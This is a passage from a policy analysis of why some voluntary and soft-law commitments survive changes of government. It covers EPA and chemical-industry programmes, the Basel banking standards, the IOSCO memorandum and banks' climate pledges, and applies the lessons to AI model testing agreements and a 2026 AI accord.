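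Later studies were less encouraging. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, excluded two of the 17 chemicals because the law already required companies to phase them out, and found little sign of a general reduction in the rest. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, followed companies to 1995. They accounted for the decline already under way when the programme started and attributed the reductions to it. Khanna had also worked on the earlier, favourable study, which makes the change of view more persuasive.

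The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, did worse. The American trade association adopted it in 1988, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people, and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but the association had no real penalty for those that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' factories with others in the industry, using data on about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996 and weighting each chemical by toxicity. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

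*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found a similar result using data on 3,278 factories up to 2001. Members' factories released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable factories owned by non-members. One explanation is that poor performers joined to share the good performers' reputation, then did little because nobody would expel them. Neither study covers the outside certification that the association later required.

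These results are a warning about the September 2026 AI accord. Unlike the early version of Responsible Care, the accord includes outside auditors, but it too lacks penalties, the weakness King and Lenox emphasized.

### What the surviving programmes share

Studying only programmes that survived, such as Energy Star, would overstate how durable voluntary programmes are. Performance Track is a useful contrast. The EPA started it in 2000 under Clinton, offering public recognition and fewer routine inspections to companies that promised to do more than the law required. It survived the change to George W. Bush, but Obama's EPA ended it in March 2009, less than two months after he took office. The agency's inspector general had found in 2007 that only 2 of 30 sampled members had met all their commitments.

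Energy Star and Performance Track were both voluntary, and both had corporate members who liked them. Energy Star also had a law, money from Congress and a label that nearly 90% of households recognize. Its 15,000 or so partners would lose a selling point if it closed. Hardly anyone outside Performance Track's membership would miss it, and environmental groups disliked its lighter inspections. The difference supports the prediction that commitments last longer when they have organized beneficiaries, especially ones the new government listens to. Energy Star seems to have had its supporters before it had a statute. Lewis studied hundreds of agencies and found that a separate budget line did not clearly protect them, so Energy Star's funding may have mattered mainly because it came with defenders in Congress.

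Energy Star's appeal to both parties also helped. The programme began as a way to reduce pollution, but a government with no interest in the climate can support it as a way to lower electricity bills. AI testing has had a similar advantage since 2025, when the Trump administration recast it as a matter of national security.

The 33/50 programme also lasted because it had a deadline. It went through only one change of president and finished before a hostile government could close it. An AI pledge with a two-year task might survive in the same way, but anyone who wants permanent testing would have to win support for each renewal.

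The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to customers. Shoppers can use the Energy Star label to choose between dishwashers. No comparable label shows that an AI model has passed a government test, so joining or leaving a testing agreement would have little effect on a company's sales. AI testing also involves far fewer companies. Five developers had agreements with the US testing centre in 2026, and a president can reward, threaten or fall out with each of them individually, as happened with Anthropic. That would be much harder with Energy Star's fifteen thousand partners, which are spread across every state.

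AI also lacks the kind of data that researchers used to judge the chemical programmes. A law required both members and non-members of Responsible Care to publish the same figures, and without it researchers could not have shown that members were falling behind. AI companies still mostly choose what to disclose.

Delay can also do more harm in AI testing than in energy efficiency programmes. If the EPA stops updating refrigerator standards for two years, people waste some electricity, but a later government can resume the work with most of the programme intact. Tests for AI models can be obsolete within months. If a government stops testing for a whole presidential term, its successor would have to rebuild the methods and the staff, and dangerous models might already be in use.

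## Financial regulators' agreements and bankers' climate pledges

People who think soft law can last usually point to finance. The Basel Accord of 1988, a non-binding agreement on how much capital banks should have, had spread to more than 100 countries by the late 1990s, although Quillin notes that it had no enforcement mechanism. Nearly four decades and many elections later, its successors still shape bank regulation in most of the world.

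But some financial commitments failed quickly. The US Federal Reserve left an international climate network three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. A climate alliance of commercial banks had lost its largest American members in the preceding weeks, and it closed within a year. The involvement of bankers and their regulators therefore can't by itself explain why the Basel standards lasted.

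### How the Basel standards work

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres. In its charter, the Basel Committee (2018) acknowledges that its decisions "do not have legal force". Members agree on standards by consensus and promise to write them into their own rules by a set date. Only those national rules bind banks. The standards are minimums, so a country may set stricter rules.

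The 1988 accord required a bank's capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, to equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Business loans counted in full, home mortgages at half their value, and most rich countries' government bonds at zero. A bank with $100 million of each would have risk-weighted assets of $150 million and need $12 million of capital.

Capital is more expensive for banks than deposits, so a country that raised its capital requirements alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. A common minimum such as the Basel standards reduces that disadvantage, but it also gives each country an incentive to undercut the others quietly, which a pure coordination rule would not.

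The committee guards against undercutting mainly by publishing peer reviews, in which reviewers compare each member's rules with the standards and grade them. In December 2014 they found the European Union "materially non-compliant" and the United States "largely compliant", according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. The EU's grade was the lowest above a fail. Lincoln Daily News reported that the committee could do no more than this "naming and shaming", and that European lawmakers defended their changes as a way to help banks finance the economy.

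The committee also tracks deadlines. In 2017 members agreed the final part of Basel III, the tougher standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and they later set 1 January 2023 as the deadline for implementing it. Nobody has withdrawn the text, but the Basel Committee reports that by 30 September 2026, more than three and a half years after the deadline, only 47% of members had fully implemented the necessary rules, though three-quarters had published them.

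### Why countries adopted them

Countries outside the committee never promised to follow its standards, but many have reasons to. Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, give several. Designing bank rules from scratch is expensive, and regulators who follow international practice are harder to blame after a crisis. Adopting the standards can help a country's banks enter foreign markets, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have encouraged it. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, attributes adoption in South Korea and Taiwan to fear that foreign markets would otherwise close to their banks.

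Large international banks therefore often want their own government to adopt the Basel standards. These banks also tend to gain from the more complex versions, which let them use their own risk models, while small and weakly capitalized banks tend to lose. A new government that wanted to abandon the standards would have to argue with some of the most powerful companies in the country.

Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, tested explanations like these by examining which economic and political conditions were associated with implementing the 1988 accord in 107 countries. Market forces explained only part of the pattern. Democracy had a consistently positive effect, one of the study's most robust results. The study also found some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely. Countries that had been through a banking crisis were also less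 likely to implement the accord, contrary to what one would expect if governments had learned from their crises.

D'Rosario and Zeleznikow (2018), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, used a neural network instead of conventional statistics and also found a positive effect of democracy, across 70 countries. This fits the evidence that democracies keep to their alliances when their leaders change. But both Basel studies are about which countries adopted a standard, and a country can adopt one under one government and neglect it under the next.

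Adoption can also be partial. Jones and Zeitz used surveys of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee to measure how much of the later standards regulators had adopted by 2015. Of these, 71 reported implementing some of Basel II, the 2004 version, but the average jurisdiction had implemented only about three and a half of its ten components. For Basel III, the average was 1.34 out of eight. The true figures may be lower, because regulators who had adopted the standards were probably more likely to answer.

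Banks may not change much even where the rules change. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, distinguishes formal from real compliance and argues that the gap between them was often large in East Asia. Most governments there promised to adopt international best practice after the financial crisis of 1997–98. By February 2004, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published no assessments under the main international programme for checking compliance. More than 100 countries adopted the accord, but that count covers written rules and doesn't measure whether banks followed them.

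### The American rules, from an increase to a cut

American regulators first tried to adopt the final part of Basel III in July 2023. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by four votes to two, with Michelle Bowman, a Trump appointee, among those against. It would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 20%, according to the consultancy Coalition Greenwich. The banks fought it hard. By November 2023 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, was promising a final rule with "broad support" on the board, according to Regulatory Report. In September 2024, eight weeks before the election, Michael Barr, the Biden appointee in charge of bank supervision, outlined a softer version with an increase of about 9%.

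Regulators never formally proposed that version. Barr stepped down from the supervision post in February 2025, and Bowman took over that June. On 19 March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026) and issued a second full proposal (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The new proposal would cut the largest banks' requirements by 2.4% (Real Estate Roundtable, *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal*, 2026). Combined with other recent capital rules, it would cut required Tier 1 capital, the best-quality kind, by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress she expected the Fed to adopt the new rules by the end of the year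 (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

About half of the retreat seems to have happened before the election, judging by the three headline figures (up 20%, up 9%, down 2.4%), though these may not be strictly comparable. Lobbying and a divided board can explain that half. The new government probably explains most of the rest, since the official who had voted against the original proposal was now in charge of rewriting it.

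The United States stayed on the committee throughout. In May 2025, less than four months after Trump took office, the governors and supervisors who oversee it "unanimously reaffirmed" that they expected members to implement Basel III, according to the Basel Committee. The American cut may be compatible with that promise. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes a widespread view that the existing American rules were "overly gold-plated" compared with the Basel minimum, which would leave room to reduce them. The peer reviewers will judge whether the cut complies, but they don't expect to publish their assessment of the American rules on risk-weighted assets until the second quarter of 2029, a few months after the next president takes office.

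This history suggests that much of Basel's durability comes from national law. The parts of Basel III that the United States adopted in 2013 remained binding on American banks throughout, because regulators can change them only by proposing a new rule, taking public comments and voting. The change of government had the most effect on the 2017 standards, which lacked this protection because the United States had not yet adopted them.

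### A memorandum that regulators use every day

The multilateral memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, is a better example of soft law that has lasted without being codified. It dates from 2002 and creates no binding obligations between its signatories. Under it, if a trader in New York uses inside information to buy shares through an account in Hong Kong, American investigators can ask the Hong Kong regulator who owns the account, and the regulator obtains the records and sends them.

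In a statement for the memorandum's twentieth anniversary, IOSCO (2022) reported 129 signatories, up from eight in the first year, and more than 5,500 requests for information. IFLR's *Best practice for IOSCO cooperation standards* reports that Hong Kong's regulator, a busy member, received 136 enforcement requests from abroad and made 104 in 2017–18, though some may have gone through separate bilateral agreements.

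Before a regulator can sign the memorandum, screeners check whether its national law lets it obtain the relevant records and share them with foreign regulators. If the law falls short, IOSCO puts the applicant on a public list, Appendix B, until it has made the necessary changes. South Korea and Uruguay were both on that list before becoming full signatories, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*. Most soft law is signed in the hope that conduct will follow, whereas a country may have to amend its statutes before its regulator can sign this memorandum. To reverse those amendments, a later government would have to change the law again.

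The other signatories can suspend or expel a regulator that stops helping, but reciprocity probably matters more from day to day. A regulator that ignores requests can expect others to ignore its own, and will then lose cases against people who keep money abroad. No party gains much by campaigning for its regulator to stop cooperating. The US presidency has changed parties four times since 2002, usually bringing a new chair to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the commission is still a signatory.

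IOSCO has also updated its text without putting the old version at risk. In 2017 it approved an enhanced memorandum that covers telephone and internet records, auditors' working papers and compelled interviews. Few regulators had the powers to join at first, and IFLR counted six signatories when the original had 118. But SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* explains that the 2002 text will remain in effect as long as any signatory wants to use it, so regulators that can't meet the new terms can continue to rely on it.

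### The Federal Reserve and the climate network

Central banks and regulators launched the Network for Greening the Financial System in 2017 to study how climate change could damage banks and economies. It had 144 members in December 2024 (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). On 17 January 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it had left, saying the network's work had "increasingly broadened in scope" beyond the Fed's legal mandate.

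The Fed had joined in December 2020, just after Joe Biden won the presidency. ESG Today's *U.S. Federal Reserve Leaves Climate Risk-Focused Central Bank Coalition* notes that Trump was still president then and that Powell was chair both times. Both decisions came between an election and an inauguration, and both suited the incoming president. AP's *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization* reports that five governors voted to leave and two, Barr and Adriana Kugler, abstained. Trump had not yet appointed anyone to the board in his second term, and two of the five were Biden appointees.

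The timing makes politics the better explanation for the Fed's exit. Republicans in Congress had criticized its membership for years, and the Fed needs to protect its independence on interest rates, which matters far more to it than membership. Banking Dive reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, announced its own exit the day after the inauguration. The Fed's stated reason may still be sincere, since the network did hope to channel money towards a greener economy, which goes beyond supervising banks.

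The Fed lost almost nothing by leaving. The network has mostly produced reports and climate scenarios, according to BusinessWorld's *Global central banks' green push hits hurdle as Federal Reserve drops out*, and non-members can also read these. Nobody was checking whether members used them. The network survived, though the American commitment to it failed.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

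The Net-Zero Banking Alliance has shut down. Banks set it up in 2021 with UN support and promised to bring the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Trump's election, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed by 7 January 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law because competing banks were agreeing on how to treat their customers. The allegation became more dangerous for the banks when Republicans were about to control the government. Canadian banks then left, and several large European banks left later.

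The alliance tried to keep its members by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). On 27 August it asked them to vote on whether it should become a source of guidance without members (UNEP FI, 2025). They agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October, but its guidance is still public.

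The closure's effect on banks' conduct is less clear. Nineteen days afterward, researchers at the London School of Economics reported that banks had made "little progress or weakened action on climate change" and that 61% of them had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change (TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025)). The closure was too recent to have caused these poor results, which suggest that many banks had been doing little to keep the promise while they were still members.

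### What separates the survivors from the failures

| | Basel standards | Securities memorandum | Climate network | Banking alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from staying | Regulators, and international banks that want access to foreign markets | Every regulator with cases abroad | Members who want a say in research that is free to all | Banks whose customers or investors care about climate |
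| Is compliance checked? | Yes, with published grades | Yes, before signing and through use | No | Weakly, mostly through banks' own targets and reports |
| Who can punish exit? | Foreign regulators and markets | Other signatories, by refusing help | Nobody | Climate-minded customers and investors |
| Partisan division in the US | Over how much capital, not over membership | Little | Strong | Strong, with legal threats against members |
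| After the 2024 election | US stays, delays and softens its rules | No US exit | US leaves, network continues | Largest US banks leave, alliance closes |

Both failures in this comparison concern climate change, so Republican hostility to climate policy might explain them however well the groups were designed. The Federal Reserve offers a partial check. It left the climate network just before Trump took office but stayed on the Basel Committee afterwards, which rules out a general dislike of international soft law as the explanation. This doesn't show whether the subject or the benefits of membership made the difference. Party division and ease of leaving also reinforce each other, because a commitment that brings powerful people little benefit has few defenders when a party turns against it.

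Each American bank that left the bankers' climate alliance put the remaining members at a greater disadvantage, because they had to compete with a bank that could lend freely to oil companies. The remaining central banks lost no business when the Fed left their climate network. AI companies' promises to slow down or add safeguards have the same problem as the bankers' alliance, while cooperation between national AI institutes mostly doesn't.

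AI companies that agreed among themselves to delay their models could face similar antitrust allegations. The American testing agreements carry less of this risk, because each is between one company and the government. The September 2026 accord looks riskier, because its signatories are supposed to meet and develop standards together. The president who signed it is unlikely to prosecute them for that, but his successor might.

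The testing agreements clearly meet one of the four conditions, which is that both sides gain. Companies get expert testing, and the government sees new models early. The agreements partly meet the condition on party division, because both political parties support testing for cyberattacks and weapons but disagree about much of what used to come under "safety".

The AI testing agreements are poorly checked. Their terms are unpublished, and no outsider reviews whether companies submit every major model or whether the testing centre does its job. Confidentiality doesn't fully excuse this. Basel reviewers publish detailed grades of a country's rules without revealing any bank's loans. Reviewers of AI testing could likewise publish how many models each company submitted, and how long before release, without describing any vulnerabilities.

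Whether leaving an agreement brings a penalty is the hardest condition to assess. The export controls of June 2026 affected Anthropic while it was cooperating with testers, so they are not evidence that it does. South Korea and Taiwan acted because they feared that foreign markets would close to companies from countries that ignored the standard. AI has no close equivalent of that threat. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because a developer that wants European customers must assess its models' risks regardless of US policy.

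The international network of AI institutes could borrow more directly from IOSCO by checking, before it admits an institute as a full member, that national law allows the institute to receive confidential test results and share them with partners abroad. That would exclude some current members at first, but IOSCO's memorandum also started with only eight signatories. The memorandum had an advantage because investigators in 2022 needed much the same bank and trading records as in 2002, whereas AI institutes would have to keep revising what they share while they were still recruiting members.
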